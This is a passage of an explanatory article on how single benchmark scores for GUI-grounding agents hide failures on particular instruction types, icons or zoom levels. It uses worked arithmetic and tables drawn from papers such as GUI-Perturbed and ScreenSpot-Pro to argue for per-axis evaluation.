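# Why a single benchmark score can hide where GUI agents fail, and how per-axis evaluation tests robustness claims

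## What GUI agents are tested on and what the score means

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It looks at a screenshot and then clicks, types or scrolls. To click on the right thing, it needs what researchers call GUI grounding, the ability to find the location in a screenshot of the element that an instruction refers to.

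Developers usually report grounding as one average accuracy over a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. The average can be high even if the agent fails most of the time on one kind of instruction, at one display setting or in one region of the screen, so some researchers vary these conditions one at a time and report a separate score for each. These separate scores are hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the ordinary score measures.

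### One step of an agent's work

GUI agents, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, typically work in a loop. According to The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*, the model receives a screenshot, the user's request and a record of past actions, and generates an action such as a click. It then receives a new screenshot and repeats the process.

Each step requires planning as well as grounding. Suppose a user wants to compare two pieces of furniture on a shopping site. The agent has to decide to tick a comparison checkbox next, which is planning, and then produce the coordinates of that checkbox, which is grounding. Some models do both at once, while other systems pair a planning model with a second model that only finds things on the screen.

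Pairing a model with one trained for grounding can raise its score a lot. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a benchmark of whole desktop tasks, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% alone and 53.1% when paired with GTA1, a grounding model. Better grounding may not explain the whole gain, because the paired system could run code as well as click.

Small grounding errors compound over a long task. If a task needs 20 clicks and each has an independent 95% chance of hitting its target, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per click, it is about 82%. These estimates are too low for many tasks, because an agent can try again if the next screenshot shows that nothing happened. They are about right for clicks that send or delete something.

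### How a click becomes a score

The scoring rule is simple. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MHVF*, a paper on a search method for grounding, count a prediction as correct if its coordinate falls within the annotated target region. That region is normally a bounding box, the rectangle that a human annotator has drawn around the element. The hit rate, also called point-in-box accuracy, is the share of items on which the click lands inside:

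$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,p_i \in B_i\,]$$

Here N is the number of items, p_i is the predicted click point for item i, and B_i is the target's box. The bracket equals 1 if the point is inside the box and 0 otherwise.

In a made-up example, a screenshot is 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, and the target is a checkbox 24 pixels square. The checkbox's left edge is at pixel 2,410 and its top edge is at pixel 1,012. Many models give coordinates as fractions of the screen. An answer of (0.6305, 0.4742) corresponds to pixel (2,421, 1,024), which is inside the box, so the item scores 1. Moving the answer left by about half a percent of the screen's width, to (0.6250, 0.4742), puts it at pixel (2,400, 1,024), ten pixels left of the box, and the item scores 0.

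Real misses are often of a different kind. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model UI-Venus-Ground-7B was told to select the comparison checkbox for a storage table but clicked the product's picture. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that correctly named "UTF-8" as its target but clicked the control beside it, labelled "LF".

The hit rate scores every miss as zero, regardless of how it affects the user. A click on blank space usually does nothing, while a click on a product picture may load another page and take the agent away from its task.

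### The grounding benchmarks

ScreenSpot-v2 is the easiest of the tests in common use. It is a corrected version of ScreenSpot, with 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. Each target is either text or an icon. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes its screens as low-resolution, with larger targets. Several small models in the paper's comparison score about 92%, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

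ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder than ScreenSpot-v2. It has about 1,581 instructions on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, in six groups: development, creative work, computer-aided design (CAD), science, office work and operating systems. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 88.0% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 27.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Much of the difficulty comes from size. Models can take in only a limited number of pixels, so they shrink large screenshots first, and Chen and colleagues note that this can erase fine details. If a model shrinks the 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot above to a width of 1,280 pixels, the 24-pixel checkbox becomes 8 pixels across.

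OSWorld-G has 564 items from desktop software, grouped by the skill they require: matching text, recognising an element, understanding a layout, or fine manipulation such as placing a cursor precisely. A further category, refusal, contains instructions with no valid target on the screen, so any click is wrong. Shi and colleagues leave out the refusal items, so an "OSWorld-G average" can cover different items in different papers.

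### Benchmarks of whole tasks

OSWorld-Verified runs an agent through a complete task and checks whether the task is done, whereas a grounding benchmark stops after one click. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented it as a new version of OSWorld, which the lab first released in April 2024. According to the summary in gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, it has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, covering files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings, and the human score is 72.4%. The result is a success rate, and poor grounding is only one reason an agent can fail a task. The score also depends on the step limit. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100.

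OSWorld 2.0 is a separate, harder benchmark from the same lab. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has weighted checkpoints, about 27 on average. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that pass per task.

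Partial scores and binary accuracy can differ widely. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% and a binary accuracy of zero.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

The strongest models now do well on ScreenSpot-Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for the model of that name, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI measured the Claude score on Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected in June from the developers' own documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4% on OSWorld, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. All three OSWorld scores are above the human figure.

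OpenAI reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Both are partial scores, so neither measures how many tasks the agent finished.

These figures are at least one release behind the frontier, so they probably understate what the newest models can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. Google also has a newer model, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls the company's strongest.

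Most per-axis studies used much weaker models, usually open ones with about seven billion parameters ("7B" in their names), which anyone can download and run thousands of times at little cost. The table lists three of them, including ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, alongside the frontier models.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld-G (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
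| GPT-6 Astra | – | 92.7 | – | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.3 | – | 85.0 | OpenAI; R&D World |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.9 | – | – | OpenAI |
| GTA1-7B | – | 49.3 | 55.1 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 88.8 | 42.1 | 65.6 | 27.4 | Shi and colleagues; Yutori |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0 | 27.3 | 45.6 | – | Shi and colleagues |

Small score differences between papers mean little, because reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark vary. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, Shi and colleagues report 27.3%, Liu and colleagues 24.9% and Chen and colleagues 23.6%. The gap is wider on OSWorld-G, where Shi and colleagues report 45.6% and Chen and colleagues 33.9%, though the missing refusal items may explain some of it.

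The procedure used to run the model affects the score even more. When Shi and colleagues gave the same Qwen model up to four enlarged crops of the screenshot and combined its answers, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 27.3% to 52.5% without further training. OpenAI labels its ScreenSpot-Pro figures "no tools", and a score without such a label is hard to compare with other scores.

The three small models are also related, since GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B both build on Qwen2.5-VL. A weakness found in all three may come from that shared base, so it is weaker evidence of a general problem than the same weakness in three unrelated models would be. A frontier model may not share the weakness, but a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro does not rule it out. That score leaves about 115 misses among 1,581 items, and the average does not show what those items have in common.

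### What the tests hold fixed

In all three grounding benchmarks, each item pairs one screenshot with one instruction for one target. The items vary, and several may share a screenshot, but a given target is normally tested only once, with one wording, at one zoom level and in one visual style.

OSWorld-G is a partial exception, because it also has a "refined" version with rewritten instructions that require less knowledge of the software. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this rewording raised GTA1-7B's score from 55.1% to 67.6%.

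In these studies, an axis is one factor that a researcher can vary while holding the rest fixed, such as the type of instruction, the zoom level or the position of the target. A cell is one combination of conditions with its own score. For the furniture site, the instruction might name the checkbox or describe it by its place below a picture, which is called a relational instruction. The browser might show the page at 100% or 70% zoom. Two wordings and two zoom levels make four cells, each with its own hit rate. Several models' hit rates drop sharply on relational instructions.

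Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results by axis or by cell, either alongside the average or in place of it. ScreenSpot-Pro already allows some of this. UI-TARS-1.5-7B averages 42.1%, but it hits 77.4% of text targets in office software and 8.3% of icons in development software. These are different items on different screens, so the gap may come from smaller icons, more crowded screens or less familiar symbols, and the breakdown cannot separate those causes.

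A perturbation can help show why a model fails. It is a controlled change to the screen, the instruction or the environment that leaves the correct answer or goal the same. For example, reducing the browser zoom from 100% to 70% moves and shrinks a checkbox, so the researcher adjusts its bounding box to match, but the checkbox is still the correct target. If the model hits it before the change and misses it after, the zoom is the likely reason, provided the model gives the same answer when asked twice under the same conditions.

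A robustness claim is a claim that performance holds up when conditions differ from the benchmark's, for instance that an agent works equally well at any zoom level. Even a high hit rate on screenshots at a single zoom level cannot support that claim. Supporting it requires testing the agent on the same targets at several zoom levels and reporting a score for each.

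## How an average hides a concentrated failure

The score for a whole benchmark is a weighted mean of the scores for its cells. If cell k holds a share w_k of the items and the model's hit rate there is a_k, the aggregate score is

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

The shares add up to 1. A weak cell lowers the score only in proportion to its share. A cell with 2% of the items can lower the score by at most two percentage points, even if the model misses every item in it.

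### One model under different mixes

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, gave three open models both direct and relational instructions for elements on web pages. UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 91.0% of targets with direct instructions, which name the element, and 35.0% with relational ones. On a benchmark with a share r of relational instructions, its score would be

$$A = 91.0(1-r) + 35.0r = 91.0 - 56.0r$$

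If 2% of the instructions are relational, the score is 89.9%, about one point below the score on direct instructions alone. Published scores for one model on one benchmark often differ by more than that. At 10%, the score is 85.4%, which still looks good even though the model misses almost two in three relational targets. At 50%, the score is 63.0%.

| Share of relational instructions | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | GTA1-7B (%) |
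|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| 2% | 89.9 | 86.1 | 92.3 |
| 10% | 85.4 | 82.7 | 90.1 |
| 29% | 74.8 | 74.7 | 85.0 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 66.0 | 79.3 |
| 100% | 35.0 | 45.0 | 65.8 |

A model that scores 93% misses 7% of the items. If all those misses fell in a cell with half the items, the hit rate there would still be 86%. In a cell with a fifth of the items it would be 65%, and in a cell with 7% of the items or fewer it could be zero. A high average therefore rules out a collapse in a large cell, but not in a small one.

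### When the mix decides which model leads

UI-TARS-1.5-7B beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on direct instructions by 4.1 points and loses on relational ones by 10.0. The two models tie when

$$91.0 - 56.0r = 86.9 - 41.9r, \qquad r = \frac{4.1}{14.1} \approx 0.29$$

UI-TARS outscores Qwen only if fewer than about 29% of the instructions are relational. Wang and colleagues' results include both rankings. UI-TARS is slightly ahead on ScreenSpot-v2, by 89.7% to 88.8%, but Qwen leads by 66.0% to 63.0% on their own web pages, where half the instructions are relational.

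The 29% figure is rough because it depends on the small gap on direct instructions, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap (88.1–93.8% for UI-TARS and 83.6–90.0% for Qwen). The intervals for relational instructions do not overlap, so Qwen's lead there is more certain.

GTA1-7B has the highest hit rate on both kinds of instruction, so it has the highest average for any mix of the two, provided all the models are scored on the same mix. Someone who only wanted the best of these three models could safely have used the average, but they would not have learned from it that GTA1's hit rate drops 27 points on relational instructions.

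### Weak cells inside ScreenSpot-Pro

Sometimes a benchmark does measure the category where models fail, but people quote only the mean. For example, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) labelled every target in *ScreenSpot-Pro* as text or icon and found a large gap in accuracy between the two. The best model tested without extra search steps, OS-Atlas-7B, averaged 18.9%, with 28.1% on text and 4.0% on icons. They suggest that professional icons are hard because they have specialised meanings and rarely appear in the web data on which many models train.

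The table below combines item counts from Li and colleagues with hit rates for two models. Shi and colleagues measured the hit rates for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured those for GPT-6 Astra in *GroundAnything*. The bottom row weights each group by its number of items.

| Software group | Text items | Icon items | UI-TARS text (%) | UI-TARS icons (%) | GPT-6 Astra text (%) | GPT-6 Astra icons (%) |
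|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 154 | 145 | 61.0 | 8.3 | 96.1 | 84.8 |
| Creative | 198 | 143 | 54.5 | 14.7 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| CAD | 197 | 64 | 37.6 | 14.1 | 95.4 | 85.9 |
| Science | 144 | 110 | 70.8 | 24.5 | 94.4 | 87.3 |
| Office | 177 | 53 | 77.4 | 41.5 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Operating systems | 107 | 89 | 45.8 | 11.2 | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| All | 977 | 604 | 57.7 | 16.7 | 96.2 | 88.2 |

UI-TARS finds more than half of the text targets but about one icon in six, so its overall score of 42.1% describes neither result well. The average would also barely change if the model failed completely on development icons. It hits 12 of those 145 icons, and missing all of them would lower its overall score only from 42.1% to 41.3%.

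The gap is much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 93.2% overall in this test. Its lowest score was 84.8%, on development icons, so the average doesn't hide a severe failure. The percentages imply that the model missed 108 items, and 71 of them (66%) were icons, even though icons make up only 38% of the benchmark.

### Why the weights need not match use

The weights in a benchmark come from how its creators collected the items. Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience of each program to go about their normal work where possible. When they came to a suitable target, they pressed a shortcut key, drew a box around it and wrote an instruction. This makes the tasks realistic, but it does not measure how often people click each target, so a button that someone uses a hundred times a day counts as one item, the same as a button they use once a year.

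The average also depends on the choice of software. MATLAB has 93 items and AutoCAD has 34, so MATLAB counts almost three times as much, though nothing suggests that people use it that much more. The mix of targets also varies by program. In the statistics program Stata, 41 of the 49 targets are icons, compared with 19 of 93 in MATLAB. If UI-TARS's icon and text hit rates for science software held in both programs, it would score about 32% on the Stata items and 61% on the MATLAB ones.

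Even the definition of an icon changes the weights. Li and colleagues count a target as an icon only if it has no text label, so a toolbar button with both a picture and a word counts as text. This puts many buttons in AutoCAD and office programs in the text group, which is easier.

These choices can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a grounding model called LocateAnything, in its hybrid mode, scored 57.05% on ScreenSpot-Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.86%, a difference of three items. Weighted by item counts, Qwen3-VL-8B did better on text targets, hitting 73% to LocateAnything's 65%, but worse on icons, hitting 31% to LocateAnything's 44%. The two would tie on a test with about 37% icons, and ScreenSpot-Pro has 38%. If only a fifth of the targets were icons, Qwen3-VL-8B would lead by almost four points.

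Averaging the twelve cells equally does not remove the problem. UI-TARS would then score 38.5% instead of 42.1%, because the 53 office icons would count as much as the 198 text targets in creative software. Someone who knows how an agent will be used can weight the cells to match, but only if the cell scores are available. They may also want to give more weight to cells where a wrong click does more harm, such as those with buttons that delete files.

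### Cells that a benchmark never samples

A benchmark may contain no items from the weak cell. The cell's weight is then zero, so its hit rate does not affect the score. Two models could give identical answers to every item in the benchmark and still differ completely on the missing kind of instruction. Publishing every answer would not reveal this difference, since none concerns that cell. Measuring it requires writing new items and running the models again.

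Wang and colleagues argue that standard grounding benchmarks leave out relational instructions. If the instructions always name their target, a model that cannot work out "the field above X" scores no lower for it. UI-Vision, a test on desktop software, is an exception because it has a separate category for spatial instructions. Shi and colleagues report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 29.3% on UI-Vision's basic instructions, 27.7% on its functional ones and 9.6% on its spatial ones. The average of the three is 22.2%. Without the spatial category, it would have been 28.5%, and the remaining results would not have shown the weakness.

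It is possible to calculate how much the missing cell could matter. Suppose a model scores A on the sampled cells and a share u of real instructions falls in a cell that the benchmark leaves out. If the model does equally well on the sampled kinds of instruction in real use, its overall hit rate there must lie in this range:

$$(1-u)A \;\le\; A_{\text{use}} \;\le\; (1-u)A + u$$

UI-TARS scores 91.0% on direct instructions. If 10% of instructions are relational and the agent hasn't been tested on them, its overall score could be anywhere from 81.9% to 91.9%. If 50% are relational, the range is 45.5% to 95.5%, which is too wide to be of much use. Only measuring the relational score narrows these ranges to single values, 85.4% and 63.0% respectively.

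In an intermediate case, the benchmark contains the weak items but nobody has labelled them as a group. The saved answers are then enough to find the weakness, but someone has to notice what the failures have in common. Medical researchers met this problem several years before anyone built today's GUI agents.

### Earlier work on hidden subgroups

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the cases it missed noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain, the usual treatment, although 80% of the positive test cases had one. When the researchers labelled the cases by whether the patient had a drain, the model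 scored 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on those without. Performance on patients without drains matters more because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The researchers called such unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification and compared three ways to find them. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. They can also inspect the errors, as the radiologist did, though they may overlook a rare pattern. A program can instead cluster the cases and flag the clusters with high error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. Clustering did not separate the known subgroups well on a set of bone X-rays.

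Face recognition researchers were already splitting results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s, much as GUI researchers now do with zoom and styling. Later studies split them by race, gender and age. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for reporting results separately for different groups of people. In their example, which uses the same arithmetic as above, a system that is right on all 90 items from one group and wrong on all 10 from another has an accuracy of 90%.

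Gender Shades, a study of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender, found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Separate averages for gender and for skin tone would have understated the problem. For the same reason, a GUI agent's scores by instruction type and by zoom level cannot replace a score for relational instructions at 70% zoom.

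Barocas and colleagues focused mainly on how the design of a disaggregated evaluation affects its conclusions. Researchers who want to confirm a difference between groups have to state their hypothesis and account for other factors that affect performance. Because this is difficult, Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. ScreenSpot-Pro's breakdown is exploratory too, since its text and icon targets also differ in other ways.

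Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to AI research as a whole in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*. They asked researchers to break results down by features likely to affect performance, explain how they combine scores, and publish the result for every test item. They cited a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They also recognized that publishing every result could not make up for missing test items. A test set drawn at random from a large dataset may not cover the situations that matter, so they wanted benchmarks that vary important features systematically.

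Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that the proposal has drawbacks. Labelling items takes work, and small groups can show differences that are due only to chance, especially if a researcher checks many groups.

Item-level results remain uncommon. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how evaluators routinely discard them after computing the aggregate score. The paper presents OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record includes the original item, the exact model input, the settings and the response. With similar records for a GUI benchmark, researchers could label the instructions years later and calculate the hit rate for a group of instructions that the benchmark's creators had not considered.

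## Naming an element or describing where it is

To find out how much an instruction's wording matters, researchers have to compare at least two instructions for the same target on the same screen.

### Two instructions for one target

Wang and colleagues built GUI-Perturbed to make that comparison. They started from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded browsing tasks that includes saved copies of the web pages. Because each copy contains the page's code as well as its appearance, a program can reopen the page in a browser and read off the exact position of every button, link and text field. The target is the element that the person used at that step of the task.

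The program uses templates to write two instructions for each target. The direct instruction gives the target's text and type, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". The relational instruction replaces the text with the target's position relative to a landmark, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The landmark is the nearest other element that a user could click or type into, and the program works out whether the target is above, below, left or right of it.

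The program also makes three altered versions of each page. One is at 70% zoom, where hit rates fell further. The researchers then checked every step by hand and kept it only if the original and all three altered versions had a correct, centred bounding box, realistic text and an instruction that fitted just one element. The final set has 390 steps.

The three models tested share a base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but differ in their later training. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on a large amount of GUI data, about 50 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) if it followed the recipe for the earlier UI-TARS. GTA1-7B adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for clicking on the target. The table gives hit rates on the unaltered pages, with 95% confidence intervals.

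| Model | Direct (%) | Relational (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 (90.3–95.3) | 65.8 (61.0–70.4) | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 (83.6–90.0) | 45.0 (40.1–49.9) | 41.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 (88.1–93.8) | 35.0 (30.4–39.7) | 56.0 |

UI-TARS hit about 355 of the 390 targets when the instruction named them and about 137 when it described their position. The targets and screenshots were the same, so the difference comes from the wording and not from small icons or crowded layouts. But describing a target's position both adds a spatial relation and removes the name, so the drop may not measure spatial reasoning alone. A result in *GUI-Primitives* (2026) supports this, as marking the two candidate elements on the screen raised models' accuracy by 35 to 57 points.

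UI-TARS, which was trained on GUI data, does better than its base model on direct instructions but worse on relational ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate correct answers made UI-TARS better at matching names but worse at understanding layout. The three models compared differ in both training data and method, so the comparison can't show whether this explanation is right.

All three models were also more accurate when the target was to the right of the landmark than when it was to the left or above. This could come from the training data or from the order in which the models process pieces of the image. The researchers say a larger controlled study would be needed to find out.

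There is some evidence that the weakness extends beyond this lineage. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for 13 models on UI-Vision, the desktop benchmark with a separate spatial category, and all 13 score lower on spatial instructions than on basic ones. UGround-V1-7B falls from 15.4% to 6.3%, and UI-TARS-72B, a larger relative of the model above, falls from 31.4% to 14.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls only from 9.5% to 7.6%, but its basic score was already low. UI-Vision uses different items for each category, so these gaps are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than those in GUI-Perturbed.

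Neither comparison includes a current frontier model. GUI-Perturbed also covers only web pages and four spatial relations, each with a single landmark. It includes none of the looser descriptions people also use, such as "the little arrow next to my name".

### Reasoning before the click

Wang and colleagues ran each model with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes a short thought about what to click before giving its action. The hit rates in the table are averages of the two.

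For UI-TARS, the gap between hit rates on direct and relational instructions was 63.3 points without reasoning and 48.7 points with it. The published figures imply that the gap shrank mainly because the model got better at relational instructions, rather than worse at direct ones. One of its two hit rates on direct instructions was 92.8%, so the other must have been about 89.2%. Whichever of these was the rate with reasoning, the relational hit rate rose by between 11 and 18 points with reasoning and stayed below 45%.

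The researchers take this as a sign that the model can work out some spatial relations step by step that it misses when it answers immediately. But the model can still click the wrong element after reasoning correctly. In one example, when told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", it correctly identified the link as "Interactions" in its written reasoning, then clicked a link on the right.

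Reasoning made GTA1 worse on both kinds of instruction. Its relational hit rate was 63.1% with reasoning and works out to about 68.5% without it. GTA1 was trained to output only a pair of coordinates and has no reasoning format of its own, so the researchers adapted the one from UI-TARS. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, so the result doesn't show that reasoning first is bad for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

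They also found that reasoning could mislead models on direct instructions, where there is little to work out. One model, asked to click an image labelled "Verizon", wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

Turning on reasoning for every click may therefore raise the hit rate on some instructions and lower it on others. The average over both kinds could then stay flat.

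### Many descriptions of one element

Two templates cover only a small part of the ways people refer to things. Someone might call a toolbar button "the Pictures icon", "the icon between Table and Online Pictures" or "the second button in the Illustrations section". *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models click the same place whichever description they get.

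The GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark has 100 screenshots of Windows software, with one target in each. Its creators used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to pick elements that are easy to confuse with others because they look alike, sit close together or do similar jobs. Among these they chose large, clearly visible ones, since GPT-4.1 often described small elements wrongly. The targets are therefore easier to click than usual, although they are harder to distinguish from other elements.

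GPT-4.1 then wrote many descriptions of each target and checked them in three rounds. First, it looked for false details. Second, it applied strict definitions of spatial words, so that "next to" meant immediately adjacent. Third, it checked whether any other element on the screen also fitted the description. Some descriptions that relied only on nearby elements still fitted more than one element, so the program added visual details to those. After a manual review, the researchers had 1,712 instructions, about 17 per target.

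They used three measures. Suppose a model receives K descriptions of one element and clicks at the points c_1 to c_K. Let c̄ be the average of those points and diag(b) the diagonal of the element's bounding box. The mean distance and worst distance are

$$d_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert c_k-\bar{c}\rVert}{\text{diag}(b)}, \qquad d_{\text{worst}} = \max_k \frac{\lVert c_k-\bar{c}\rVert}{\text{diag}(b)}$$

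Both are then averaged over the screenshots. The third measure, the out-of-box rate, is the share of all instructions for which the click lands outside the box, or 100% minus the hit rate.

The distance measures describe consistency, not accuracy. A model that clicked the same wrong button 17 times would get a perfect score of zero on both. A single stray click can also raise both measures sharply. For example, if 16 clicks land on the same point inside a target 24 pixels square and the seventeenth lands 340 pixels away, the out-of-box rate is only 6%, but the mean distance is 1.1 box diagonals and the worst distance is 9.4. The out-of-box rate is more useful for someone who wants to know how often an agent will click the wrong thing.

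The researchers tested 12 models. The table shows out-of-box rates for seven of them under three conditions, with their ScreenSpot-Pro hit rates for comparison.

| Model | All descriptions: misses (%) | Clearest description, reworded: misses (%) | Screenshot as a smaller window: misses (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro: hits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5 | 3.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6 | 2.5 | 38.9 | 49.6 |
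| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6 | 1.3 | 39.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4 | 2.7 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 54.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2 | 4.8 | 73.1 | 27.6 |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4 | 7.6 | 87.9 | 39.5 |

Rank on ScreenSpot-Pro is a poor predictor of rank here. UI-TARS scores higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, but misses more often across descriptions (20.6% versus 13.5%). Jandial and colleagues, who tested the 7B version of UI-TARS, list its ScreenSpot-Pro score as 61.6%. According to ByteDance (2025), that score belongs to a larger version, and the 7B version scored 49.6%, which is still higher than Operator's 36.6%.

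This reversal does not prove that Operator copes better with varied descriptions, because Operator may just be worse at hitting small targets. ScreenSpot-Pro has tiny targets on very large screens, while this benchmark has big, visible ones. The reworded instructions give a better comparison. For these, the researchers took the clearest description of each target and added spelling mistakes, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased it. On these instructions, Operator missed 3.0% of the time and UI-TARS 2.5%, so the two are about equally good at finding these targets when the instruction is clear. With the full range of descriptions, UI-TARS's miss rate rises by 18 percentage points and Operator's by about 11.

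UI-TARS does slightly better than Operator on the distance measures, with a mean distance of 0.30 box diagonals compared with Operator's 0.32. Jandial and colleagues call Operator the least sensitive of the 12 models, but that is true only of its out-of-box rate. They give no confidence intervals, and 17 descriptions of the same element are not independent tests, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance.

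### Which descriptions cause the misses

Nine of the 12 models missed less than 5% of the time on the reworded instructions, and the worst, Jedi-3B, missed 14%. Models that can find "the Pictures icon" can usually also find "the picturs icon". They miss more often when the description identifies the element by different features.

Jedi-7B is the extreme case. Xie and colleagues, who trained it, report a score of 91.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, yet it missed 77% of the time when instructions described where an element was. A fault in the test, such as a mistake in converting the model's coordinates, is unlikely to explain this result, because it would also have spoiled the results on reworded instructions, where the model missed less than 8% of the time.

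Jandial and colleagues also sorted descriptions into three levels of specificity. The most specific gave clear visual and positional details, the middle level gave vaguer versions of both, and the least specific gave only a position. Miss rates rose as the descriptions became less specific. This agrees with GUI-Perturbed, whose relational instructions give the target's position and type but not its name or appearance.

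Mentioning a position does not in itself lower scores. One of OSWorld-G's original instructions is to open the filter function for search settings. Xie and colleagues changed this to clicking a button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar, which adds a spatial relation but also describes the button's appearance. Scores generally rose with the refined instructions, from 46.5% to 59% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 57.1% to 63.7% for UI-TARS-72B, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than two points.

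In a system with separate planning and grounding models, the planner writes the instructions for each click, so developers can tell it to include the target's name and appearance. That would remove many purely relational instructions before they reach the grounding model. It wouldn't help much on a page with ten identical "Delete" buttons, where only position distinguishes the right one and a wrong click could delete something important.

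### Changing the image around the target

Jandial and colleagues repeated the test with two changes to the screenshots. In the first, they shrank the whole screenshot and pasted it onto a desktop background, like a program window that doesn't fill the screen. All 12 models missed more often. Operator's miss rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 41.2% to 73.1%. The researchers attribute this to greater visual complexity, but shrinking the screenshot also shrinks the target, and the test does not separate the two effects.

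The second change cropped the image to the target and its neighbours. Eight of the 12 models then missed more often, and UI-TARS's miss rate rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. Cropping should have helped if the models had missed because they couldn't see the target well. It may have removed information that some descriptions relied on, such as a panel's name or the target's position in the whole window.

The mean distance improved for all 12 models under cropping. A crop leaves less room for a click to land far from the target, so the distances may shrink even when a model chooses the wrong element just as often.

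Enlarged crops did help Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are often too small to see clearly. On the sensitivity benchmark, the targets are already visible, and the hard part is working out which one the description refers to. Zooming in before clicking may help an agent see small targets without helping it match a description to the right one.

### Searching for instructions that fail

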